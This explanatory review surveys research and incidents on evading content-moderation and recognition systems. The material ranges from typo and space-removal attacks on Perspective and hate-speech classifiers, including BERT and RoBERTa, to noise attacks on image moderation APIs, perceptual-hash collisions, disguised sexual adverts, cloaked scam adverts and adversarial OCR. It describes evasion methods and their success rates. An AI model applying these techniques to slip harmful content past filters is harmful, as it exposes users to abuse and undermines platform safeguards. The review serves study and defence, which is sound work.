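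Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences. When the researchers added "not" to the sentences, so that people were "not stupid" or "not idiots", the scores stayed between 65% and 84%. The scores evidently depended far more on the insulting words than on the meaning of the sentence. Hosseini and colleagues suggested running a spelling checker before scoring the text, but warned that this could produce more false alarms.

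A Jigsaw product manager quoted in the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos* welcomed the research and invited academics to help find Perspective's shortcomings. The company said the model was still in development.

### Hate-speech classifiers, and Perspective again

Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018), in *All You Need is "Love"*, tested text classifiers on a much larger scale. They rebuilt seven published hate-speech models, trained on either Wikipedia comments or tweets, and automatically altered the hateful items in each test set. The alterations changed letters within words, added or removed spaces, or appended harmless words.

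Five of the models process a post as a series of words. They replace any word that was not in their training data with the same "unknown" symbol, so a typo can hide the word that would have led a model to flag the post. Removing the spaces turns a whole post into one unknown symbol. The other two models process short runs of characters, many of which a typo leaves unchanged.

Adding harmless words to an abusive comment exploits a different weakness. A classifier that weighs all the words together lets pleasantries offset an insult, even though an insult makes a comment abusive however polite the rest is.

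The researchers' most effective attack removed the spaces from hateful posts and added the word "love". They measured its effect with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines a model's precision with the share of hateful posts it catches. All five word-based models fell to 0.01 or less, from between 0.36 and 0.79, so they caught almost no hateful posts. The character-based models fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

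An invented example gives a rough idea of what the smaller drop means for evasion, which F1 doesn't measure directly. A model that catches 75 of 100 hateful posts and wrongly flags 25 harmless ones has an F1 of 0.75. If its F1 falls to 0.52 while its false alarms stay the same, it catches about 44 hateful posts, so it misses about 41% of those it used to catch.

Training the models on altered posts restored much of their performance against most of the changes, but it gave word-based models no useful improvement when the spaces were missing. Character-based models could work without spaces, which lowered their F1 score by at most 0.03.

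The models were unreliable on text unlike their training data, even when no one had altered it to evade them. Those trained on Wikipedia comments scored 0.86 on similar comments but between 0.24 and 0.50 on three collections of tweets. (These figures average the scores for hateful and ordinary posts.) Insults that differ from the training data may therefore escape detection without being disguised.

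Gröndahl and colleagues then retested Perspective on the nine sentences from 2017. The service describes a comment as unlikely to be toxic if it scores below 0.40.

| Version of the nine sentences | Scores in 2017 | Scores in 2018 | Below 0.40 in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79–0.91 | 0.88–0.99 | 0 of 9 |
| With the 2017 alterations | 0.02–0.20 | 0.38–0.94 | 1 of 9 |
| Without spaces, with "love" added | Not tested | 0.15–0.37 | 9 of 9 |

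Google had clearly updated the service, and most of the old tricks no longer worked, but a new one worked on every sentence. The Next Web's *Google's AI to detect toxic comments can be easily fooled with 'love'* (2018) also credited Google with improvements. The outlet had asked Google for more information, but its article includes no reply.

Later papers disagree about how much Perspective improved. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) says that Perspective had improved "in leaps and bounds" in response to criticism, but it mainly discusses false alarms on words for race, religion and gender. *Not-in-Perspective* (2026) reports no significant improvement since the 2017 test, but it is about negation, the "not stupid" problem, which Gröndahl and colleagues did not retest. Google may have dealt with many of the misspellings and made little progress on negation.

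*Not-in-Perspective* also quotes advice from Google's code repository against using the software for automated moderation, because "the models make too many errors". If a website follows that advice and uses the scores only to decide what its moderators read first, an altered insult still drops down the queue. Google will close the service at the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

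### Noisy pictures

Google's Cloud Vision service names the objects in a picture, finds faces, reads text and estimates how likely the picture is to show adult or violent material. In *Google's Cloud Vision API Is Not Robust To Noise*, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran (2017) tested it in April 2017 by adding more and more random specks to pictures until none of the service's labels fitted the originals.

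On 100 ordinary photographs, the attack required replacing an average of 14.25% of the colour values, and it worked on every photograph at 35%. Forty portraits needed more noise, 23.8% on average, before the service stopped detecting a face. In one example, the service identified a mammal in a picture of a gazelle with 92% confidence, but with noise added, its top answer was "ecosystem".

The researchers made random changes to the pictures, without calculating anything from the model, and the changes were large and easy to see. Other researchers had already found that image classifiers do badly on noisy or blurred pictures. An ordinary noise filter largely solved the problem, and the service gave filtered pictures nearly the same labels as the clean originals.

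The sample contained no banned pictures. Hosseini and colleagues inferred that noise would get inappropriate images past a filter. This is plausible, but a service that fails to name a teapot might still recognise nudity. They reported no response from Google. *Countering Inconsistent Labelling by Google's Vision API for Rotated Images* (2019) says that the service had become more robust over the previous few years but still mislabelled rotated pictures.

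Other companies' services had the same weakness as Google's. Goodman and Wei (2019), in *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations*, applied noise, rotation and colour changes to 100 pictures of cats and submitted them to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. They report success rates of about 100%, except against Amazon, where the rate was about 50%. They suspect that Amazon's service cleaned up pictures before analysing them. Microsoft's service had recognised the cat in only 58 of the 100 unaltered pictures, so a failure rate calculated over all 100 would include 42 failures that the attack did not cause.

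### Five services and 300 pictures

Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) tested the moderation functions themselves in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*. They submitted 100 pornographic pictures, 100 violent ones and 100 of politicians, whom some services also flag, to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba. They then altered only the pictures that a service had flagged, so their success rates measure how often the alterations got a flagged picture past the filter.

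Ordinary image processing, such as adding noise or changing the brightness, had a success rate of about 100% against every service. But the researchers kept increasing the strength of the noise or brightness change until a picture got through, and large changes in brightness badly damaged the picture's quality.

Three other methods changed fewer pixels and concentrated on the people in the picture. Their results varied enormously.

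| Service | Kind of picture | Flagged before alteration, out of 100 | Evasion rates of the three methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Pornography | 95 | 13–46% |
| Baidu | Violence | 32 | 88–100% |
| Baidu | Politicians | 45 | 60–96% |
| Google | Pornography | 90 | 59–78% (two methods) |
| Google | Violence | 30 | 8–75% (two methods) |
| Alibaba | Pornography | 67 | 12–36% |
| Alibaba | Violence | 67 | 49–72% |
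| Alibaba | Politicians | 49 | 46–86% |
| Amazon | Pornography | 84 | 50% (one method) |
| Amazon | Politicians | 57 | 84% (one method) |
| Microsoft | Pornography | 54 | 54–91% |

The paper's abstract says that these methods succeeded over 90% of the time. In fact only four of the 27 results are above 90%.

The services also missed a great deal without any attack. Google's detector flagged just 30 of the 100 violent pictures, and Microsoft's flagged 54 of the pornographic ones. Baidu's flagged 95 pornographic pictures, and the most successful of the three methods got 46% of those past it. Under that attack, Baidu's detector would have missed about 49 pictures in all, the 5 it never caught and 44 more. Microsoft's missed 46 with nobody attacking it. (The count is a little harsh on Alibaba, because Li and colleagues left out pictures that its service had referred for manual review.)

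Two of the methods sent repeated queries. They always needed fewer than 3,000 per picture, and more than half of the successful attacks needed 1,000 or fewer. An earlier black-box method had needed an average of 1.2 million queries. The companies' free allowances covered the whole experiment.

An ordinary user of a social network would find this harder. The network chooses the service and may not show users the scores, so an attacker would have to guess the service and open an account with it. The detector may also be only one of several checks, as the text-recognition module was in SpamAssassin. A platform can also consider an account's history or user reports.

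Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies and received "very active and positive acknowledgements", though this does not mean the companies fixed them. The defences the researchers tried had mixed results. One common noise filter cut the success rate of one attack method to below 5% on pornographic pictures but only halved it on violent and political ones. Filtering also made the detectors somewhat less accurate.

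### Attackers who do not need to hide

The dots, specks and missing spaces in these tests were easy to see, but most academic work on defences assumed an attacker who makes changes too small to notice. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that this assumption had little to do with real security. Ian Goodfellow, whose gradient sign method had helped start that line of research, was a co-author.

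Gilmer and colleagues found well over fifty papers that used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it by no more than a small, fixed amount. The defence wins if the classifier still gives the right answer. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real attacker who would have to obey those rules, and sorted attackers into five classes by what they are free to submit.

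| Class | What the attacker can submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given item, with changes that nobody can detect | No compelling example found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given item, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated boxing match, or an intimate image that someone posts to harass the person in it |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets past a face-recognition camera and a guard |
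| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the right kind of content | Spam, malware, or any offensive picture that a troll can get online |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone |

A pirate streams the pay-per-view boxing match to people who have not paid. Software compares the stream with the original broadcast and shuts the stream down if the two match. The pirate has to show this fight because the audience wants it, but can alter the picture in any way that leaves the fight watchable. The viewers know that the stream is illicit and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border to watch for free.

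The uploader of the harassing image doesn't need help from the people who see it, who may have no interest in giving it. The image does its harm as long as they can recognise the person in it, even if it is grainy or discoloured. In both cases the attacker is making a content-preserving change, and it doesn't matter whether anyone notices it.

Invisible changes are a small subset of the changes that preserve content. An attacker who can use any content-preserving change does at least as well as one limited to invisible changes, and usually better. A defence that stops every invisible change may therefore achieve very little, because the attacker can make a visible one instead.

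Gilmer and colleagues tested a defence for handwritten-digit recognition that nobody had broken when each pixel changed by no more than 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They ignored that limit and altered only the background, leaving the digits legible. The defended network misread every altered picture. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the network, drew a line across the picture at random. Half the time, it caused an error within six queries.

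An even simpler option, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, is to change nothing and hope that the classifier makes a mistake. A year later, Li and colleagues found that this would have worked against Google's violence detector 70 times out of 100. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made a classifier slightly worse on ordinary pictures, which made this attack more likely to succeed.

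Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on some of this. In remarks under his own name, he defended research on small perturbations as basic science that might later help security. He also argued that a model's safety depends less on how many errors it makes than on whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them reliably and carry them over to other models.

### When a person also checks

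Subtle changes may still be worth the trouble if a person checks what the software has passed. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can give the attacker better deniability or go undiscovered for longer. In their face-recognition example, the disguise has to look natural only because guards are watching. Without the guards, the attackers could wear anything that fooled the camera.

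On a platform, though, hiding the specks gives the uploader only limited protection. A moderator who sees an intimate image will remove it whether or not the specks are visible, because the image itself breaks the rules. Hiding them mainly conceals the attempt to cheat, which is of some use to the uploader because a moderator who notices the specks may ban the account or show the picture to the engineers who maintain the filter.

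The invisible attack is less suited to cheques. If software reads a $100 cheque as $900, a clerk who looks at the image sees an ordinary $100 cheque next to the wrong sum. Gilmer and colleagues make this point about the scenario that Papernot and colleagues had proposed. The mismatch would only get the payment reversed sooner, so a fraudster might prefer a traditional forgery, which also deceives the clerk.

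The critique applies well to moderation filters. Visible changes were enough to evade the filters in the service tests, and the altered pictures that researchers later collected from real platforms were also conspicuous. The critique is weaker where the altered item has to look innocent to its recipient, as it sometimes does in image matching.

### Matching against known images

People and websites often resize and compress pictures, so platforms match them using perceptual hashes, which give similar pictures similar codes. Allowing a larger distance between matching codes catches more altered copies but also more unrelated pictures.

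Hao, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *It's Not What It Looks Like*, explain why this compromise favours an attacker. The distance between two pictures' codes only roughly matches how alike the pictures look to people. A more faithful measure exists but takes more computing. An operator comparing each picture with billions of others has to limit the computing per comparison, while an attacker can use the more faithful measure on the few pictures that matter to him.

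The researchers' real-world targets were reverse image search engines, which find copies of a picture on the web, not moderation filters. They concluded that deliberate alterations were highly successful against TinEye and Bing and moderately successful against Google and Yandex. On Google, 64% of altered portraits no longer brought up a true match among the first ten results. Bing had found a true match for only 34% of the unaltered portraits, so its failure on the altered ones is less striking.

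Combining several different hashes did not solve the problem, because an attacker could prepare a picture to defeat all of them at once. Hao and colleagues suggested letting users switch on a more tolerant search when they are investigating a suspicious picture and can accept more false matches. False matches are less acceptable in a moderation filter, because an innocent user may lose an account.

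Copyright matching faces the same conflict, but there is much less evidence about it. Gilmer and colleagues say that pirates already alter video to get past it, citing a news report about films on YouTube. That would be a confirmed use, although the news report does not measure how often the alterations work.

The most heated dispute about matching was over NeuralHash, which Apple announced in 2021. Apple planned to compute codes for photographs on users' devices before they were uploaded to iCloud, and compare them with codes of known child sexual abuse material. Other companies computed codes on their own servers. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation in encrypted systems, reports that researchers objected to NeuralHash because they had produced adversarial examples that misled it and feared that the technology would turn every Apple device into a surveillance tool.

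In *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues tested the hash on ordinary pictures. They concluded that it was not robust and that deep perceptual hashing was generally not ready for scanning on users' devices. Part of the problem is that anyone with the device also has the model and can attack it as a white box. White-box access proved a large advantage in Sun and colleagues' later tests of perceptual hashes.

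Struppek and colleagues also found that an attacker could force false matches by giving a harmless picture the code of an entirely different one. Someone who saved the picture might come under suspicion without knowing why. They warned that a government could identify its critics by circulating such pictures among people likely to save them. The picture does have to look ordinary, or the targets will not keep it, but nobody will compare it with the unaltered original, so it belongs among Gilmer and colleagues' non-suspicious inputs.

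Apple had commissioned outside experts to assess the system's security and assured users that the risk of wrongly flagging an account was low. A low rate of accidental matches does not stop someone from designing a picture to match.

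## Altered images and text found on real platforms, 2019 to 2026

In *Stealthy Porn*, Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2019) looked for pictures that other people had altered and posted, whereas the researchers in the service tests had altered the pictures and comments themselves. They searched about four million images from two Chinese social networks and reported more than 4,000 sexual advertisements that had evaded at least one widely used detector, though the alterations they describe were easy to see.

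### Sexual adverts on Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo

Baidu Tieba, a collection of forums, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging service, both ban sexually explicit pictures. Advertisers post them anyway to draw attention to the web address, messaging-app ID or QR code printed on them. Most of the adverts were for pornography or sex apps. Others promoted gambling sites, drugs or goods for video games, and some on Tieba advertised child sexual abuse material.

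Yuan and colleagues collected 4,042,698 images between March and August 2018. On Tieba, their software repeatedly checked the newest 150 posts in each of the 63 busiest forums to collect pictures before anyone deleted them. On Weibo, it collected pictures from comments on posts by accounts with more than 10,000 followers.

Disguised adverts are hard for software to find, so the researchers built their detector, Malèna, around two things advertisers cannot hide. Customers must be able to read the contact details and see enough of the sexual content to be interested. Malèna first looks for text or a QR code and drops any picture with neither. A standard object-recognition network then finds and outlines each person in the picture. Next, a classifier classifies each person separately, using the outline to discount the surroundings, so noise in the background or over one figure affects the result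 less. If any of the people appears in explicit content, the picture goes to four existing detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai. Malèna reports the picture only if at least one of the four fails to flag it.

The researchers trained the classifier on 85,000 pornographic pictures and about 102,000 harmless ones. The classifier improved greatly when they added pictures of athletes and close-ups of clothing and body parts to the harmless set, because sport also involves a lot of bare skin.

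In a test on 500 hand-labelled pictures, half of them disguised adverts, Malèna flagged 233, of which 212 were adverts, a precision of 91%. It missed the other 38 adverts, so its recall, the share of adverts it found, was 85%. In 26 of those 38 cases it failed to detect the text. The false alarms included comics, athletes, and photographs of hands and feet.

The 91% cannot be applied directly to the full search, because adverts made up about one in a thousand pictures there, compared with one in two in the test. Malèna wrongly flagged 21 of the 250 test pictures that were not adverts, or 8.4%. At that rate, a search of four million pictures would have produced about 340,000 false alarms, yet this one reported only 4,353 pictures in total. Either the non-adverts in the test were unusually difficult or people removed the false alarms afterwards. Yuan and colleagues call their finds "confirmed"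 in the introduction, which suggests a manual check, but elsewhere they write that the system detected all 4,353 automatically.

Taken at face value, 4,353 is about one picture in 930. Disguised adverts made up about one in 240 pictures in the Weibo comments, compared with about one in 1,100 on Tieba. Yuan and colleagues also checked 80,000 pictures from popular tweets and found six, or about one in 13,000. They attribute the difference to China's stricter censorship, which gives advertisers there more reason to disguise their pictures.

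### What the 35.6% means

Of the 4,353 pictures, 35.6% passed all four detectors. Yahoo's detector caught the most, at 39.7%, while Clarifai's caught 28.5%.

These figures make the detectors look worse than they were, because a picture entered the collection only if at least one detector had already missed it. Suppose 1,000 disguised adverts were online and all four detectors caught 600 of them. The study would have discarded those 600 and kept 400. If 142 of the 400 passed every detector, the paper would report about 36%, although only 14% of all the adverts had passed all four. Nobody knows how many pictures the study discarded, so the share for all disguised adverts could be anywhere below 35.6%. The absolute number is more reliable. Four separate products all failed to flag about 1,550 explicit adverts.

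The selection rule also doesn't require that a picture has been altered. Li and colleagues' tests had shown that detectors miss plenty of unaltered pornography, and an unaltered advert that one detector missed would have qualified. The paper's counts suggest that the selection did include some unaltered adverts. The paper sorts the changes into seven kinds and records 5,897 instances. It also reports that 816 pictures had at least three kinds each, which accounts for at least 2,448 instances and leaves at most 3,449 for the other 3,537 pictures. If the counts are right, at least 88 pictures showed none of the seven kinds.

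The researchers couldn't measure an evasion rate because they didn't have the adverts' unaltered originals to test on the detectors. Instead, they applied five of the seven kinds of change, at several strengths, to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures. Both detectors they tried, Google's and Yahoo's, became much worse at recognising the content after some of these changes. The changes can therefore cause a detector to miss an image, but this doesn't prove that they caused each miss in the collection.

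All the pictures had also appeared on a platform that bans them, at least long enough for the researchers' software to copy them. Baidu sells one of the four detectors and owns Tieba, the source of 78% of the pictures. Its detector flagged 35.5% of the collection. Weibo supplied only 958 pictures, too few to account for all those flagged, so Tieba must have displayed hundreds of pictures that Baidu's own detector could recognise. Baidu may not have run the detector on every upload, or may have run it with different settings or only after publication, so disguise may not be the reason these adverts got through.

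### Effects from a photo editor

Nearly half of the pictures had added noise, and about a third were partly covered. A quarter were rotated and a fifth blurred. Changes of colour, overlaid textures and semi-transparency were much rarer. Detectors rely partly on skin colour and on the edges of shapes, and most of these changes disturb one or the other.

Anyone with a photo editor can make such changes without knowing which detector a platform uses or how it works. Computed perturbations take more work, and being nearly invisible does little to help these advertisers. Gilmer and colleagues made a similar argument in 2018.

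Yuan and colleagues looked for computed perturbations by searching their finds for clean-looking pictures that had passed all four detectors, including pictures without any advertising. They found none. To check whether Malèna could detect such pictures, they made 200 using a strong gradient-based attack on Yahoo's model. Yahoo's model passed all 200, and Malèna caught 196. The researchers concluded that the advertisers probably used a fixed set of tricks.

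That is good evidence against nearly invisible attacks on Yahoo's model or a similar one. It is weaker evidence against computed perturbations in general, because someone could compute a perturbation strong enough to see, and a person might mistake it for ordinary noise. But an advertiser who could get past the detectors with a stock effect would gain little from the extra work.

The advertisers disguised their contact details as well. They used hollow, handwritten or semi-transparent lettering, which OCR reads badly, and in more than 200 pictures they replaced sensitive words with slang, sound-alikes or emojis. For example, they wrote "penguin" for the messaging service QQ, whose logo is a penguin. A common open-source scanner could not read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, but they still opened in WeChat, the app customers were likely to have on their phones.

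The researchers inferred an intent to evade detection from the pictures, the text and the detectors' outputs. The inference is strong for the adverts as a group, because blurring a picture or renaming the app that customers should use makes an advert less attractive, so advertisers would have little reason to do it unless it helped keep the advert online. The inference is weaker for single pictures, because Yuan and colleagues also found that some advertisers had taken others' pictures and erased the original contact details. A patch over part of an image might therefore hide a competitor's phone number instead of a body.

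### The people behind the pictures

Yuan and colleagues linked those of the 4,353 pictures that shared sexual content or contact details, and found 19 campaigns of more than ten pictures each. The three largest contained 2,458 pictures, more than half of the total. The largest ran on Tieba from April to July 2018, with 1,314 accounts posting 1,325 pictures across 50 forums. All the pictures in it had QR codes, which led to at least seven sex apps. Of these pictures, 1,238 were versions of a single image with different combinations of noise, blur and other changes.

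The many versions of one image are the clearest sign of intent in the study. The advertiser may have been trying variations until some got through, or making copies different enough to avoid matching a version that moderators had already removed, as email spammers had done a decade earlier. The pictures alone don't show which. Because so many of the images came from a few busy groups, the percentages for each kind of change reflect those groups' habits more than those of advertisers generally.

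The adverts came from 3,080 Tieba accounts and 472 Weibo accounts. By 30 August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the Tieba accounts, while 399 of the Weibo accounts were still active. The comparison is unfair to Weibo, because the researchers finished collecting from Tieba in mid-July and from Weibo only five days before the count.

Of the 731 accounts that were still active, Yuan and colleagues judged 377 to be ordinary users' accounts that someone had taken over. This agrees with the 51% in their conference slides, but the paper's introduction puts the number at 1,676. The hijacked Weibo accounts had typically posted nothing of their own for months or years before they began leaving adverts under popular posts. Accounts that existed only for advertising made more than 30 posts a day, often meaningless ones. If the platform trusts accounts with an innocent history, stolen accounts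 would help an advertiser get past moderation without changing the picture.

Malèna was a research tool. It took about 2.3 seconds per picture on one graphics card, which was too slow to check uploads as they arrived, although more hardware would speed it up. Its designers acknowledged that someone who knew how it worked could probably evade it too.

### The Christchurch video

In a terrorist attack in March 2019, a gunman murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the killings on Facebook Live. Facebook removed the video after the police contacted the company, and used the video's hash to block further copies. The video tested hash matching rather than the classifiers that the Chinese adverts tested.

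*Update on New Zealand* (Sonderby, 2019) reports that Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the Christchurch attack video in the first 24 hours. The company blocked more than 1.2 million of them at upload and removed the other 300,000 or so, about one in five, after users had posted them. This share doesn't show how often copies evaded the filter, because some of the 300,000 may have gone up before Facebook had a hash to compare them with, and both numbers leave out copies that nobody found. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* cites a later total of 4.5 million removals, but that figure covers all content related to the attack.

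Facebook found more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attack video. Rosen's *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* gives two explanations. A core group worked together to keep uploading versions they had edited to defeat Facebook's matching. A much wider group made matching harder by accident when they filmed a television or computer with a phone, recorded their screens, or re-cut the video for a website. Their reasons for sharing it ranged from support for the killer to curiosity and condemnation.

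The first group would be a serious, confirmed use of altered video against a moderation filter. But Facebook is the only source for it, and Rosen doesn't say how many of the 800 versions or 300,000 late removals came from that group. Accidental changes also seem to have mattered a great deal. Many of the later copies carried traces of a screen recording that someone had linked to on the message board 8chan, such as the web browser's bookmarks toolbar, and Sonderby says screen recordings were harder to detect.

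An edit changes a video's hash in the same way whether it is deliberate or accidental, so Facebook could improve its matching without knowing anyone's motive. The company also began matching the soundtrack, which caught copies whose picture had changed too much for the existing system. It shared more than 800 versions of the video with other companies through an industry database.

Facebook relied mainly on hash matching here because its classifiers had missed the original broadcast, which the gunman did not have to alter to get past them. Rosen explains that a classifier needs many thousands of examples to learn from, and there were few videos of this kind. A classifier sensitive enough to catch them might also flag thousands of harmless streams of violent video games, making the real emergency harder to find.

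Newshub's *More copies of Christchurch mosque attack video found on Facebook, Instagram* (2019) describes nine versions that were still on the two platforms seven weeks after the attack. All were posted in the week of the attack, and each had been cut to show only part of the shooting. The cuts may explain how the copies survived, but people also shorten videos because they want an extract.

### Misspellings in real comments

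Intent is even harder to judge in text, where people misspell words for many reasons. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues collected spellings that people really use instead of inventing them. They gathered more than 600,000 variants from over 18 million sentences in nine collections, which included hate speech and sensitive search queries. Their method groups words that sound alike, treats look-alike characters as the letters they resemble, and keeps a variant only if it is within a few edits of the original word. For example, it matches "republikan" to "republican" and "dirrrty" to "dirty".

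Le and colleagues then checked how realistic the misspellings in earlier laboratory attacks had been. They produced variants of offensive words using three well-known programs that alter characters according to fixed rules (TextBugger, VIPER and DeepWordBug) and their own collection, ANTHRO. They then counted how many of the variants had appeared in real comments.

| Source of the variants | Found in 34 million news comments (variants of over 3,000 words) | Used by at least 50 people on Reddit (variants of five words) |
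|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 7.1% | 51.6% |
| VIPER | 0.13% | 3.2% |
| DeepWordBug | 0.27% | 0% |
| ANTHRO | 55.7% | 82.4% |

ANTHRO was expected to do well because its variants came from human writing. The low figures for the other three programs are more informative. VIPER mostly swaps letters for accented or similar-looking characters, which commenters apparently almost never do, and a platform can undo many of these swaps by converting the characters back. A defence tuned to these programs may therefore work well only against attacks that people rarely use.

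Human-written spelling variants worked at least as well for an attacker. Le and colleagues built a program that finds the words that most influence a classifier's score and replaces them with variants from the collection. It got past the language models BERT and RoBERTa in about 83% and 91% of attempts, respectively. They report that it reduced the precision of Google's Perspective service to 12%. When they trained BERT on the human-written variants, its precision on such text was 3–14% better than Perspective's.

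The success rates still come from laboratory tests, in which a program chose where to put the real spellings and tried alternatives against the classifier. Le and colleagues observed only what people wrote, so their collection is not a record of 600,000 evasions. Some writers stretch a word for emphasis or capitalise part of it to make a jibe, as in "democRATs", and others make spelling mistakes. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a later paper on the same kind of text, explicitly distinguishes altered text from evasion by defining a text perturbation without requiring it to fool a model.

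Some of the writers were surely trying to get past a filter, but we can't tell from the collection how many. The disguised words in the Chinese adverts are better evidence of deliberate evasion, because the advertisers were selling something the platform banned and altered the words that would have revealed it.

### Adverts that look harmless

Platforms and regulators give the clearest statements about intent, because they can see who paid for an advert, which accounts belong together and what happened after earlier removals. Their recent cases mostly concern advertising. But platforms have a commercial interest in describing their opponents as sophisticated, and much of what they report is allegation that no court has ruled on.

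Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025) announced a lawsuit in Hong Kong against Joy Timeline HK, the company behind the CrushAI apps, which use AI to make fake nude pictures of real people without their consent. Meta alleged that Joy Timeline had repeatedly tried to get around Meta's advert review after Meta removed earlier adverts. Meta also said that some advertisers of such apps use harmless pictures to avoid its nudity detector, while others register new web addresses to replace the ones it blocks.

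Using a harmless picture is simpler than adding speckles and blur, as the Chinese advertisers did. They kept the nudity because it attracted customers, so they had to hide it from the software. An advertiser who can attract customers with the words or the link can leave the nudity out, and the detector will correctly find none. Meta responded with a system designed to find these adverts even when they show no nudity, and with matching to find copies of adverts it has already removed.

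CrushAI also got past moderation through persistence, using dozens of web addresses, hundreds of advertiser accounts and thousands of separate adverts, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception.

A year later, Meta's platforms still carried such adverts. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year*, counted 11,336 between February and early September. Meta eventually removed 85.7% of them, but by then the adverts had reached millions of users. It took no action on 1,616. Meta told Indicator that criminals were again adapting their tactics to get around moderation. But 5,909 of the adverts, just over half, promoted web addresses or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to the company. Reusing a reported address takes very little adaptation, so a failure to act on known information explains those adverts at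 least as well as clever evasion does.

Another technique, called cloaking, hides the destination of an advert. The linked website recognises the platform's review system and shows it a harmless page, while ordinary users see the real one. Meta (2026) announced in February that it was suing an advertiser in Vietnam over cloaked adverts for heavily discounted designer goods. It alleges that customers paid for items that never arrived and then faced repeated charges to their cards. If the allegation is true, the deception was almost certainly deliberate, because a website has to be set up to show reviewers a different page. Cloaking can work even when the platform's classifier makes no mistake, since the classifier may classify the harmless page correctly and never receive the real one.

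In the same announcement, Meta reported sending legal warnings to eight former business partners that had offered to restore banned accounts or rented out access to accounts that its systems treated as trusted. Like the hijacked accounts on Tieba and Weibo, these rented accounts came with a good reputation.

Regulators in the European Union have examined whether platforms do enough to prevent evasion. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam adverts that were shown billions of times in the EU. Many featured AI-generated or manipulated pictures of public figures who seemed to recommend an investment. These pictures were meant to deceive viewers rather than moderation filters. Scammers published the adverts in bulk through fake accounts, many of them automated. The Commission says Meta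 failed to take adequate measures to detect these accounts. Meta rejects the findings, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta ordered to protect users From AI scams on Instagram, Facebook* (2026), and says that it removed 159 million scam adverts in the past year.

In June 2025, the European Commission preliminarily found that failures in the online marketplace AliExpress's moderation systems allowed "manipulation by malicious traders" (Euronews, 2025). That wording is broad and could include altered product photographs. In July 2026, the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act over the sale of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods (European Commission, 2026). The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that traders got round the product checks partly by listing goods in the wrong category, where the requirements were looser. It adds that AliExpress had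 too few staff and too weak controls to stop them.

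## Laboratory attacks on text recognition and bank cheque software, 2018 to 2026

Papernot and colleagues, who proposed the attack on cheques, and Graese and colleagues, who dismissed it, both based their evidence on pictures of single digits. In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked a complete text-recognition (OCR) program, the popular open-source Tesseract. They slightly altered pictures of printed words so that Tesseract read them as their opposites, such as "hire" as "fire" and "ascend" as "descend".

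Song and Shmatikov's attack was white-box, because anyone can download Tesseract's trained network. They chose 120 pairs of antonyms that look alike and rendered the words in 16 type styles. In 13 of the styles, Tesseract read the word they wanted more than 90% of the time. The lowest rate was 79%, in plain Courier.

Song and Shmatikov then altered whole pages from Hillary Clinton's published emails. Tesseract read the date of a dinner as Thursday 21 May instead of Tuesday 19 May, and a request to stop by for 5 minutes as one for 50. In another email, it read "increase" as "decrease" in two places, which reversed a statement about American forces in Afghanistan. A program that checks whether the output makes sense might flag an odd word, but Song and Shmatikov point out that wrong dates and numbers are difficult to detect this way. A cheque is better protected than most documents against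 a misread number because it states the amount twice.

### Why reading a line differs from labelling an object

An image classifier chooses one label from a fixed list for the whole picture, whereas Tesseract converts an image of a line of text into a string of characters whose number and positions are not given in advance. Its network divides the line into narrow strips and, for each strip, assigns a probability to every character and to a "blank", which stands for no character. The program then merges adjacent repeated characters and deletes the blanks, so "c, a, a, blank, t, t" becomes "cat".

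Many sequences can produce the same string, so the string's probability is the sum of theirs:

p(*t* | *x*) = Σₐ ∏ᵢ p(*a*ᵢ | *x*)

Here *x* is the image, *t* is the string, *a* runs over every sequence that reduces to *t*, and *a*ᵢ is the symbol in strip *i*. In practice, the program follows only the most promising sequences.

An invented example shows why this makes a particular misreading harder to produce. Suppose the digit 1 covers two strips, and in each the network gives "1" a probability of 0.6, "7" a probability of 0.1 and the blank 0.3. The sequences "1, 1", "1, blank" and "blank, 1" all reduce to "1", so its probability is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.72. An attacker who wants a 7 alters the second strip to swap its probabilities for "1" and "7". The most likely reading is now "17", at 0.36, while "1" and "7" have 0.27 each. The change has added a digit instead of replacing one, and the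 attacker must also alter the first strip to get a 7.

The network also takes the neighbouring characters into account when it reads a strip, so a change that makes Tesseract read the "in" of "include" as "ex" may not work on the "in" of "internally". The attacker can't simply copy an altered word that works in one document into another, and has to compute the change again each time. The misspelt insults that fooled Perspective were much easier to reuse.

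Tesseract also returns nothing if an image is too noisy. This was a problem when Song and Shmatikov printed their altered words and scanned them back in, because a change large enough to survive the scanner often made the image too noisy for Tesseract to read. They show one success, in which Tesseract read a printed and scanned "superiority" as "inferiority". The change was about five times as large as in their digital examples, and the word was visibly noisy.

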